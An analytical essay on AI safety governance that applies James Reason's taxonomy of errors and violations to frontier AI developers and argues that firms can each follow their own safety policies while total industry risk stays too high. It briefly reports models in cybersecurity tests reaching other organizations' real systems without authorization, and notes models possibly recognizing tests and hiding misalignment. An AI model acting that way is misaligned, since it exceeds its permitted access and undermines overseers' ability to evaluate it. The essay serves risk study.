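# When every AI developer follows its own safety policy and the total risk is still too high

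## Errors, violations and the case that fits neither

Safety science is the study of how accidents happen in hazardous work and how to prevent them. Its standard vocabulary for the human side of accidents comes largely from the British psychologist James Reason, who began in the 1970s by studying absent-minded errors in daily life and later studied nuclear plants, ferries, railways and hospitals. Reason sorted unsafe acts into errors and violations. An error is an action that departs from what the person meant to do, or a plan that was wrong for its goal. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure that applies to the person or organization, and most people who commit one mean no harm.

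The companies that develop the most capable AI models present a harder case. Each writes its own policy on how to test and safeguard a model and when to release it. All of them could follow their policies exactly while their combined risk was still well above what a society should accept. Nobody would have made an error or broken a rule, so it is not obvious how to classify the situation or whom to blame. The classification has practical consequences because safety specialists treat errors and violations differently.

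### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Reason's own starting point was a slip. Darby (2014), in *Error Messages*, retells the story from Reason's book *A Life in Error*. Reason was making tea one afternoon when the cat howled to be fed, and he opened a tin of cat food and spooned some into the teapot. Both routines were so familiar that he could do them without thinking, and the noise made him mix a step from one into the other. This was a slip because both plans were sound and the error was in carrying them out.

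A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to post a letter. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is bad. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, gives the example of a driver who misjudges an overtaking manoeuvre in an unfamiliar, underpowered car.

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason tells these apart by the person's intention. If the person did not intend to act, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. If they intended to act but the action did not go as intended, it was a slip or a lapse. If the action went as intended but missed its goal, it was probably a mistake. He then divides mistakes by whether the person had a rule for the problem. Some people misapply a rule they know, or apply a bad one. Others have no rule and reason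 their way to a wrong answer, like the junior doctor who does not realize that a patient with kidney disease needs a different dose.

Slips, lapses and mistakes could all happen at an AI company. An engineer makes a slip if she means to turn on the public product's filter for questions about weapons but turns it on only in the test version. A team has a lapse if it intends to repeat its safety tests after the last round of training but forgets in the rush before launch. Testers make a mistake if they conclude that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack because it failed in a trial without any of the software a real attacker would supply. They may not discover the mistake for a long time.

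Reason also excluded luck from his definition of error. As Darby reports it, he held that a pedestrian struck down by falling space debris has failed to cross the street but has not erred, and that a golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree and onto the green has not played well.

### Routine, optimizing, situational and exceptional violations

Reason concluded from the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 that errors were only part of the subject. The operators made one serious slip, undershooting the power level they wanted. They then deliberately continued their test, shutting down safety systems one after another. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, another chapter of *The Human Contribution*, he sorts such deliberate departures from the rules by what drives them.

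Routine violations are shortcuts that have become habits. Reason compares them to the muddy tracks people wear across the grass in a city park when they don't follow the architect's paved paths. They are common where procedures are clumsy and nobody punishes a breach or rewards compliance. At a hypothetical AI company, reviewers might routinely sign the release checklist without opening the test logs because no one has ever asked whether they opened them. Optimizing violations serve a personal goal such as excitement. For example, a driver might speed for fun, or a hypothetical researcher might lift the limits on an autonomous agent overnight to see how far it gets.

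Situational violations occur when people can't do their job without breaking a rule. Managers add a prohibition after each accident, so the range of permitted actions shrinks over the years, but the range of actions the job requires may not. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. But when the coupling shackle was too short, a shunter could attach it only while the buffers were compressed, so he had to stand between the wagons as the engine pushed. Several shunters died each year. An AI company could create a similar conflict if it forbade staff to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) off a secure cluster, but also required a safety test that runs only on machines outside it. A team that copied the weights to run the test would be committing a situational violation, arguably for conscientious reasons.

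Exceptional violations occur in rare or novel circumstances. For example, a parent with a badly hurt child in the car might drive through a red light. Reason describes a worse case, which has happened more than once. A pipeline inspector jumps into a pit, hydrogen sulphide overcomes him, and his colleague, trained to stay out and radio for help, jumps in after him. Similarly, during a break-in, an engineer at an AI company might override a rule requiring two people to approve any change to the servers.

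### Why the label decides the remedy

Errors and violations tend to have different causes. *Framework for analysing risk and safety in clinical medicine*, an article on hospital safety, attributes errors mainly to problems of information, such as forgetting and inattention, and violations more often to problems of motivation, such as low morale and the bad example of senior staff. *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants* makes much the same distinction between thinking and attitude.

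The remedy depends on the cause. HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, says that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, but better design can make them rarer and help a system survive them. For mistakes, it recommends training based on good procedures, and HSA adds drills and decision aids. For violations, both regulators tell employers to find out why people break the rule, rewrite unworkable procedures, explain the reasons for sound ones, remove incentives to cut corners, and make detection more likely.

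It is unclear how much enforcement adds. Reason cites a study by Verschuur, Hudson and Parker of 182 operators on a North Sea platform. Four factors explained 64% of the variation in rule-breaking: whether the operators expected to break rules, whether they saw a better way to work, how skilled they felt, and how well the job was planned. A model in which people comply only under supervision and threat of punishment explained 20%. Combining the two models explained only 67%. The study covers one workforce, and expecting to break rules is so close to actually breaking them that including it probably inflates the 64% figure. Still, the result supports Reason's advice to increase the benefits of compliance before increasing the penalties for violations.

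A safety manager needs to know whether an unsafe act was an error or a violation, because the remedies differ. Penalties do little to prevent absent-minded slips, such as putting cat food in a teapot, and better information does little when someone knows the rule and has reasons to ignore it.

### What the division presupposes

Calling something an error or a violation requires identifying an agent, a standard the agent had, and a departure from that standard. The standard is the agent's own intention or goal for an error, and a rule that applies to the agent for a violation. The pedestrian under the space debris had an intention, but it failed without any departure on his part. The shunter departed from a rule, whether or not the rule was a good one.

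Reason later turned from operators to organizations, which might seem to take him outside this framework. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) argues that front-line staff are rarely the main instigators of a disaster. Reason cites an analysis that identified 387 root causes of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, and estimates that operators initiated only about 8% of them. Most of the rest lay in maintenance and in decisions by the organization and its managers. He calls such decisions latent failures because their damage can lie dormant until a local event triggers it. For example, the managers of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, had earlier refused on grounds of cost to fit warning lights on the bridge.

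This widens the search for an agent but still requires one. Reason traces latent failures mainly to the errors of senior decision makers. His list of likely sources also includes regulators, who are outside the company, but they too are people who made bad decisions. His scheme allows for tasks that no rule covers and for rules that are themselves bad, but it has no ready place for a result that nobody decided on and that exceeds a limit nobody had set.

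### Safety frameworks, absolute risk and marginal risk

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests, safeguards and decides to release its most capable models. Companies began to publish such policies voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organization that tests AI models. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published policy, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report at least twelve in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* and note that the number had more than doubled within the year.

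Most frameworks work by capability thresholds, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as levels of performance or capability that trigger specific safeguards. The developer tests a new model, judges whether it has reached a threshold, and if so applies the safeguards for that threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several examples from 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, a stricter tier of protections, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT-Agent as having "High" capability. Both companies acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that their models had reached the threshold.

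The developer writes the framework, applies it and may rewrite it. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls the policy its "voluntary framework" and lists nine versions in less than three years. Lawmakers have begun to take an interest, and METR's survey also covers guidance from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and from California's Senate Bill 53, but the company still largely chooses the content.

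Few frameworks specify how much risk is too much. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) lists the lack of a well-defined risk tolerance among their main deficiencies, and ten months later *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found the definition of acceptable risk underdeveloped across the industry. A developer that follows its framework, running the tests and applying the safeguards it promised, has therefore not usually shown that the chance of a catastrophe is below some figure.

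When developers do speak of amounts of risk, they may mean absolute risk or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the whole risk that a model or company poses, compared with no such model existing. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, such as the models rivals have already released. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1% without advanced AI, and a new model would raise it to 3% if it were the only one of its kind. Its absolute risk is 2 percentage points. If rivals' models have already raised the chance to 3%, the same model may raise it only to 3.1%, so its marginal risk against that baseline is 0.1 percentage points.

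GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, and lists several possible baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, and the company's own previous model. The result depends on which baseline a developer picks, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent in specifying it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that adding 5% to the toll of heart attacks would do far more harm than adding 5% to the toll of shark attacks, so a marginal risk figure should measure the amount of added harm rather than the percentage change.

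### The puzzle

Take five developers. Each limits its own absolute risk of causing a catastrophe to 1% a year and stays within that limit. Suppose that the acceptable total risk, meaning the probability that at least one developer's systems cause a catastrophe, is 2% a year. If the five risks are independent, the total is nearly 5%. The numbers are invented, and real frameworks, as just noted, seldom contain any. They make it possible to state the puzzle exactly:

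(i) Each developer meant to do what it did, carried it out as planned, and estimated its own risk correctly.

(ii) Each developer did only what its policy allowed, and no other rule forbade it.

(iii) Total risk is above the acceptable level.

When all of these conditions hold, the industry is in collective overshoot. The developers in the example limit their absolute risk, so the puzzle does not depend on measuring risk against a favorable baseline. Counting only marginal risk can make the overshoot worse, but five developers with strict limits and honest risk accounting are enough to cause it.

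Anthropic comes close to describing this situation in the current version of its policy, where it writes that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers, and that it cannot commit on its own to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. But its concern is that a careful developer will pause while careless ones continue, and the total risk can be too high even when no developer is careless.

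Whether a developer has made an error in Reason's sense depends on what its plan was meant to achieve. If it believed that its own 1% limit would keep the world safe, it made an error, because the plan did not produce that result. But a developer that knew the limit governed only its own share of the risk, and held that share at 1% as planned, has not made an error, even though it presumably wants a safe world. The other developers' shares are outside its control, much as the space debris was outside the pedestrian's. The comparison is imperfect, since a developer can anticipate its rivals and the pedestrian could not see the debris. That difference may well bear on blame, but foreseeing that the total would be too high does not mean that the developer's own plan failed.

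The case doesn't look like a violation either. The rules that applied to the five developers were their own policies, and they followed them. The excess risk comes from all five combined, and as a group they have no intention, no policy and nobody who decides for them. If a law or an agreement limited the total risk, there would at least be a standard to depart from.

Reason conceded that his categories leave a gap. At the start of the chapter after his account of violations, he writes that an act "need be neither an error nor a violation" and can still turn out to be unsafe. But he says that only the consequences determine whether an act was unsafe, whereas in collective overshoot the risk is too high even in a year when nothing goes wrong.

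### Three cases that look the same from outside

An observer who knew only the total, nearly 5%, could not tell collective overshoot from several more familiar troubles.

One case is a single reckless developer. Suppose four developers each run a risk of 0.1% and a fifth runs 4.5%. The total is about the same as when all five run 1%, but the fifth developer accounts for most of it, whether or not its own policy permitted that much risk. Reducing its risk to 0.1% would cut the total to about 0.5%. When all five run 1%, correcting one developer isn't enough. Closing one company leaves a total of about 4%, closing two leaves about 3%, and three would have to close to bring it down to 2%.

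Alternatively, the developers may be cheating. Suppose their policies limit each of them to 0.4%, which would keep the total just under 2%, but all five secretly run at 1%. These are ordinary violations, like those of the shunters, and the ordinary remedies apply, including inspection, penalties and examining why the rule was so unattractive. Full compliance would solve this problem, but not collective overshoot, in which every developer already complies.

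The remaining case that resembles collective overshoot is honest miscalculation. For example, four developers each run at 0.1% risk, and the fifth believes its risk is 1% when it is actually 4.5%. The total appears to be about 1.4%, which is acceptable. Better testing would correct this mistake, whereas in collective overshoot it would confirm what each developer had already reported.

Miscalculation is the hardest of these to rule out, because nobody can yet measure such risks to a tenth of a percentage point. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot say in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. If a real industry exceeded its acceptable total risk, there would probably be some bad estimates and some broken promises, and correcting both might still leave the total too high.

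## What it means for total risk to be too high

A figure for total risk means little until we know what counts as a catastrophe, what period the figure covers and whose systems it includes. Hardly anyone would treat a 2% yearly chance of a very expensive cyberattack like a 2% yearly chance of human extinction. The five-developer example, with a risk of 1% a year for each developer and an acceptable total of 2%, doesn't specify the kind of catastrophe.

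### The arithmetic of the five-developer example

The easiest way to find the total is to start with the chance that nothing goes wrong. Each developer has a 99% chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, meaning that a failure at one company makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all five get through is 0.99 multiplied by itself five times, or about 95.1%. The total risk is what remains:

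1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9% a year

Adding the five risks gives 5%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts any year in which two developers fail. For risks this small, the difference hardly matters.

Risk accumulates over years in the same way as it does across developers. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. Even an industry that kept to the 2% limit every year would face an 18% chance over the decade, so the limit is rather lenient.

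To keep the total risk within a limit of 2% a year, each of the five developers can take about 0.4%. If a sixth developer enters the market with the same policy and also keeps its own risk to 0.4%, the total rises to about 2.4%, even though the original five haven't changed their conduct. All six would then have to reduce their risk to about 0.34% each to bring the total back to 2%.

The original limit of 1% per developer would have been adequate with two developers but not with three, so nobody can tell from a developer's policy alone whether its limit is strict enough. A limit per company also means that a developer can double the risk it is allowed by splitting into two companies.

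### Failures with a shared cause

The total depends heavily on the assumption that the developers' failures are independent. If all five rely on the same safety technique, and only a hidden flaw in it can lead any of them to cause a catastrophe, then in a given year either all five fail or none do. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1%, the same as for a single developer, and the industry is within its limit. If instead no two developers can fail in the same year, perhaps because governments would shut down the others after the first catastrophe, the total is exactly 5%.

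| How the five failures are related | Total risk per year |
|---|---|
| All five fail together or not at all | 1.0% |
| About half of each developer's risk comes from a cause common to all five | 3.0% |
| The failures are independent | 4.9% |
| The failures never coincide | 5.0% |

The total risk is always at least as high as the largest single risk and never higher than the sum of them all. If society's limit were 6% or 0.5%, the relation between the failures wouldn't affect whether the total exceeded the limit, and the answer would be the same in every row. With a limit of 2%, whether the total exceeds it depends on how the failures are related.

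A low total risk isn't very comforting, though, if it is low because the developers' failures share a cause. In every row of the table, the expected number of developers that cause a catastrophe in a year is 0.05. If they all fail together, catastrophes come in only one year in a hundred, but then five come at once. A society that could recover from one catastrophe but not from five might reasonably prefer independent failures, even at nearly five times the total risk.

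Aircraft engineers worry about shared causes for a different reason, which is that they build in backups, so a catastrophe usually takes two failures at once. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American aviation regulator's guidance on showing that an airliner's systems are safe enough, gives an example that pairs a failure that happens once in a million flight hours with a hidden fault that is present a thousandth of the time. Together they would occur once in a billion flight hours, but only if they are independent. The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and asks for specific studies of it. Engineers look for equipment installed so close together that one part can damage another, for outside events such as bird strikes and burst tires, and for design or maintenance errors that affect several parts alike.

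In an aircraft, a common cause makes a catastrophe more likely because it disables the backup along with the main system. Among the five developers, one failure is enough for a catastrophe, so a common cause makes it less likely that at least one will fail. Both effects could occur in AI. A developer's layers of safeguards are similar to an aircraft's backups, and a flaw common to all the layers would raise the developer's risk above the 1% it had calculated. If the same flaw affected the whole industry, it would raise every developer's risk and also make their failures coincide.

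Anthropic's filing for its share listing in October 2026 contains a small example of a common cause. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, an outside evaluation partner made a configuration error that left models connected to the open internet during cybersecurity tests, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no access. Four models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The error occurred in one developer's tests, but an evaluator that works for several developers could make the same error in all their tests.

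### Risks that change one another

So far we have assumed that each developer's 1% risk doesn't depend on what the others do. When developers affect one another's risks, adding up their separate figures can overstate or understate the total.

Total risk can exceed the sum of the risks that developers report, even though the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. A developer normally tests its own systems alone, and two systems may do together what neither can do by itself. For example, one developer's model might find flaws in a power grid's software but refuse to write code to exploit them, while a rival's model will write the code but can't find the flaws. Each developer tests its own model, finds no way for it to cause a catastrophe and reports no risk from this source. But an attacker who subscribes to both could use one to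 find the flaws and the other to write the code. If combinations like this added 2% a year to the five-developer example, the total would be 6.8%, and the additional risk would not appear in any developer's figures.

Aircraft engineers study neighboring equipment to find any malfunction that is tolerable by itself but does more harm by upsetting the system next to it. Methods for finding such interactions in AI are much less mature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* includes the unsolved question of how risk models can capture these interdependencies with so little historical data.

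One developer's safety work can also lower another's risk. A company might publish a better way to detect misuse, or use its model to repair flaws in widely used software, which would leave less for a rival's model to exploit. Suppose one of the five developers does such work, and without it each of the other four would run a risk of 1.5% instead of 1%. Closing that developer would then raise the total risk from 4.9% to 5.9%, whereas the total would fall to 3.9% if the other four stayed at 1%. These figures are invented, and developers have an interest in exaggerating how much they help. But because such effects are possible, we can't tell from a developer's own risk how much safer the world would be without it.

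### Thresholds for one system and limits for all

A total of 4.9% is too high in the example only because the example sets the acceptable level at 2%. Collective overshoot presupposes a limit on the total. If nobody has set one, calling the total too high is a judgment about how much risk society should accept. That judgment may well be right, but measuring the risk is not enough to establish it.

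Existing proposals mostly concern the risk from a single model or company, not the total. The companies that agreed at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks also promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk from a model or system intolerable. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues for stating some thresholds directly as risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm that a company will accept. A threshold fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that the risk is acceptable after all once it has a finished model it wants to release. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that must stay under a number has a reason to produce a low estimate. The paper therefore recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and that companies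 base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. It regards regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define acceptable risk, since doing so means weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much society should give up for safety.

One of its examples is a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon when it releases a system. A hundred such releases would increase the chance by about one percentage point, even though the increase from each may sound tolerable.

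Other industries also set limits for a single unit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites the British nuclear regulator, which considers the risk of death to a member of the public from one plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A limit per plant gives people reasonable protection if few of them live near more than one plant. But an AI catastrophe could reach people anywhere, so everyone is exposed to the risk from every developer. A limit per developer does not cap anyone's total risk unless something also caps the number of developers.

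*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) finds that even the smaller task of adding up one system's risks is unfinished. Under their frameworks, developers mostly decide separately whether to accept each risk, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The criteria for accepting all of a system's risks together are "often absent or left implicit". Established risk management has some methods for this, including a weighted sum and a rule that permits a risk if an equal or greater reduction elsewhere offsets it. It is unclear how well they would work for AI, where one would have to add the chance of a chemical attack to something as diffuse as the erosion of trust. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

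That finding concerns the different risks of one system. The paper mentions adding up risks across developers only in another open question, about how to measure risk in a way that remains "sensitive to ecosystem-level risk accumulation". So it supports the claim that criteria for a total are missing, but mostly for the total risk of a single system, while the five-developer example requires a total across developers.

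Two further proposals from 2026 come close to setting a limit on total risk, but neither does so. *CENTRY* (2026) sets a risk budget and divides all of it into maximum shares for datasets, hardware and models. The system is acceptable only while its estimated risk stays within the budget. This is the right form for a limit on the industry, but *CENTRY* applies it to the components of a single AI system. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) does look at the whole sector. It would score a model by multiplying its training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach. The most autonomous system in the sector gets an autonomy factor of 1, and the most widely deployed gets a reach factor of 1. If every developer's models became more autonomous together, the autonomy factors would stay the same. The scheme could therefore help a regulator see which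 models need the most attention, but those two factors cannot show that the whole sector has become more dangerous.

### How aviation got to one in a billion

Aviation has done what these proposals do not, though only for a single aircraft. Its best-known safety figure is that a catastrophic failure condition should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Such a condition is a failure or combination of failures that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of those on board. The figure began as a share of a total, though it looks like a standard for each hazard.

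In the 1960s, according to the FAA, the British Civil Aviation Authority was working out how to certify Concorde. It put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that all the catastrophic failure conditions in Concorde's systems together should cause no more than one severe accident per ten million flight hours.

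That was a limit on the total, so nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it until someone had analyzed every hazard and added up the results. The authority dealt with this by assuming that an aircraft has no more than a hundred such conditions and giving each an equal share of the one in ten million, which is one in a billion. The American regulator adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers since.

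The shares keep the total risk within the limit only if the assumption of a hundred conditions holds. An aircraft with two hundred conditions, each at one in a billion, would have twice the risk the original limit allows, even though every system met its own standard. Aviation has some protection against this because one manufacturer designs the whole aircraft and must assess its systems together as well as separately. Nobody has that role for the five developers, and nobody has set a maximum number of developers from which to calculate their shares.

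Even in aviation, the one-in-a-billion figure has a limited role. The FAA states that its probabilities are not goals for the accident rate, and that meeting the figure is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur. No single failure is allowed to lead to a catastrophe, however improbable it is. The original limit also covered only accidents caused by the aircraft's systems, and it applied per flight hour, so twice as much flying means twice as many expected accidents. While a passenger cares mainly about the risk per hour in the air, the total risk from the whole industry matters for AI catastrophes that could affect everyone.

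### Is the total too high now?

The available evidence consists mainly of developers' ratings of their own models and experts' estimates for AI as a whole.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed recent example of a developer's rating. One part assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The report states its main claims in words rather than numbers. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". It considers it "very unlikely" that the models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and if they do, "somewhat likely" that the company's precautions would prevent catastrophic harm. The report also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that their capabilities might change suddenly as they grow.

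We can't tell from words like these whether a developer is within a limit of 1%. A reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, which leaves a 0.4% chance of an unnoticed misalignment that the precautions fail to contain. Another might take them to mean 5% and 55%, which leaves more than 2%. Both readings are reasonable, but in the five-developer example the first would be an acceptable share and the second would use up the whole industry's allowance. The same problem arises when adding up the risks from several companies. If five developers all rated their risk "low", the total would be about 0.5% if the word meant 0.1%, and 4.9% if it meant 1%.

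The ratings do change in response to events. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one rating from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The misalignment rating for the later Claude Mythos 5.2 remained "low", according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the blogger thezvi, who tentatively agrees with it. But he describes such assessments as largely a matter of impression, because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides whether it amounts to crossing a threshold. He rejects the company's decision on another threshold, for how much its models speed up AI research.

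Outside review has added only a little so far. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August rating on behalf of METR. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says in summary that they criticized the method but agreed that the risk is low. This gives some reassurance about one developer and one kind of risk, but it does not cover the other companies or the combinations of models that no single company tests.

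Experts who estimate the danger from AI as a whole don't have to add up the risks from individual companies. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within the next thirty years at 10 to 20%, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. Spread evenly over thirty years, that is about 0.35 to 0.75% a year, well below the 2% in the five-developer example. The comparison mostly shows how lenient a 2% annual limit on extinction risk would be, since it would allow a 45% chance of extinction over the same period.

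A stricter standard gives the opposite result. The British nuclear regulator considers a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death to a member of the public from one plant unacceptable. Extinction would kill everyone, so on Hinton's estimate each person's average annual risk of death from AI-caused extinction alone is at least 35 times that level over those thirty years. If his estimate is roughly right and society should be no more tolerant of AI than of a nuclear plant, this risk is far too high.

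Both conditions are open to dispute. The estimate is one researcher's judgment about systems that mostly don't exist yet, and if the danger comes late in the thirty years, the risk this year could be much smaller than the average. The standard for a nuclear plant also doesn't automatically apply to a technology with different benefits. The argument gives a serious reason to worry that the total is or will become too high, but it doesn't show that the industry is over an acceptable limit now.

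Hinton's figure would not establish collective overshoot, because it combines the risk that careful developers' policies permit with the risk from reckless developers, broken promises and honest mistakes. The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests, for example, came from an error. To find collective overshoot, one would have to estimate how much risk would remain if every developer kept to its policy and had measured its own risk correctly.

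## How company policies treat the risk that rivals already pose

In the five-developer example, each policy sets a fixed risk limit of 1%. Real policies are less rigid, and several let a company accept more danger from its own models when its rivals' models are already dangerous.

In October 2025, GovAI found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated that the companies might compare their models with competitors' models when assessing risk. The reasoning is that if a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, a second model that offers the same help may add little danger. The second company may then see no point in paying for safeguards against that use.

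Other industries rarely accept a rival's risk as a reason to relax safeguards. GovAI remarks that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport rules compare new systems with existing ones, but only to make sure that the new system is no more dangerous than the state of the art. The nearest parallel is virus research, where one more laboratory working on a virus that others already study may add little risk, but all of those laboratories are strictly regulated.

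### What the clauses permit

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), titled "Marginal risk", covers the case where a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower the safeguards it requires of its own models in the same area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share evidence that they are.

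Google DeepMind's provision has become narrower. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but it may still lower the security around a model if publicly available models with weaker security have much the same capabilities.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on course to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a much weaker condition applied. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge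 the overall risk and press the US government to act. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this clause with a more elaborate procedure.

| Policy | What a rival's risk can change | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards | Its own added risk is small; it acknowledges the overall risk and lobbies for regulation |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic may go ahead although industry-wide risk is high | It explains the comparison with rivals; its board and trustees approve if the comparison plays a major role |
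| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower safeguards in the affected area | Overall risk does not meaningfully increase; OpenAI stays more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Google DeepMind may lower its security level | Similar models with weaker security are publicly available |
| Meta, February 2025 | A dangerous model may fall below the "critical" threshold | The catastrophe could happen without this particular model |

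It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep its marginal-risk clause when it rewrites its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced the rewrite in August after concluding that the framework no longer fits the systems it builds. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In November it published safeguards for research, internal use and public release, including training without internet access, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

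### How Meta's test can clear two dangerous models at once

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first decide whether a model is dangerous and then consider their rivals. Microsoft and Amazon compare the model with what already exists earlier, while judging what it can do. Microsoft considers what the model adds to available tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon considers how much the model helps beyond public research and existing tools, which might include rivals' models. Meta also builds the comparison into its threshold. As GovAI quotes its framework, a model is critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model", and Meta calls such a model "uniquely enabling".

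Suppose two companies have each finished a model that could guide a small group through making a deadly pathogen. The group would succeed with either model but fail without one. Each company asks whether the attack could happen without its own model, and each correctly concludes that it could, because the group would use the other company's. Neither model is uniquely enabling, so both companies may release, and an attack that was impossible becomes possible. The danger comes from having at least one such model available, but neither company had to consider a world with none.

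If one company finishes a year before the other, its model fails the test because the group has no substitute yet. So the test can stop the first dangerous model if the company that builds it uses the test. If that company follows a different policy and releases the model, every later model of the same kind can pass. The test also gives neither company a reason to withdraw its model, because the other company's model would still be available.

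A better question would be whether the attack could happen if no model had this ability. Both companies would then have to answer no, and both models would count as critical. Still, if only one company holds back, the group has the other model and the world is no safer. The marginal argument is therefore sound advice to one company about what it can achieve alone, but it is the wrong standard for what the two may do together.

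GovAI cautions that it is unclear how Meta applies its test in practice. It also points out that Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release a model below the critical threshold, which may lead it to accept weaker safeguards. In GovAI's view, other companies could then cite Meta's model as a reason to weaken their own safeguards.

### What a company must know about its rival

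According to GovAI, a company that wants to relax its safeguards without raising total risk must judge that a rival's model has reached a dangerous level of capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same.

The first is difficult even for a company's own models, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results and press releases, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. The rival's safeguards are just as hard to judge, because companies keep some of them secret, a model's behavior does not reveal all of them, and different techniques can give equal protection. GovAI says companies also seem to lack rigorous methods for evaluating their own safeguards.

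A company that overestimates its rival's model, or underrates the safeguards around it, may lower its own safeguards without good reason. Competition gives it a motive to make these errors. Underestimating the model is less serious because the company then keeps its safeguards.

Even a company that judged its rival perfectly would still have to work out the effect on the total, which depends on the type of risk. For deliberate misuse, GovAI lists three conditions that must hold for the total to stay the same:

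- The people who want to do harm know about the rival's dangerous model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

GovAI considers the first two questionable and the third unlikely. To see why the first matters, suppose that 100 groups a year want help with a serious cyberattack. Sixty of them would find and use the rival's unguarded model. The other 40 know only a more popular product, whose safeguards stop them. If the popular product's developer relaxes its safeguards to the rival's level, the number of groups that get help rises from 60 to 100. A marginal analysis that assumed everyone already had access would put the increase at zero.

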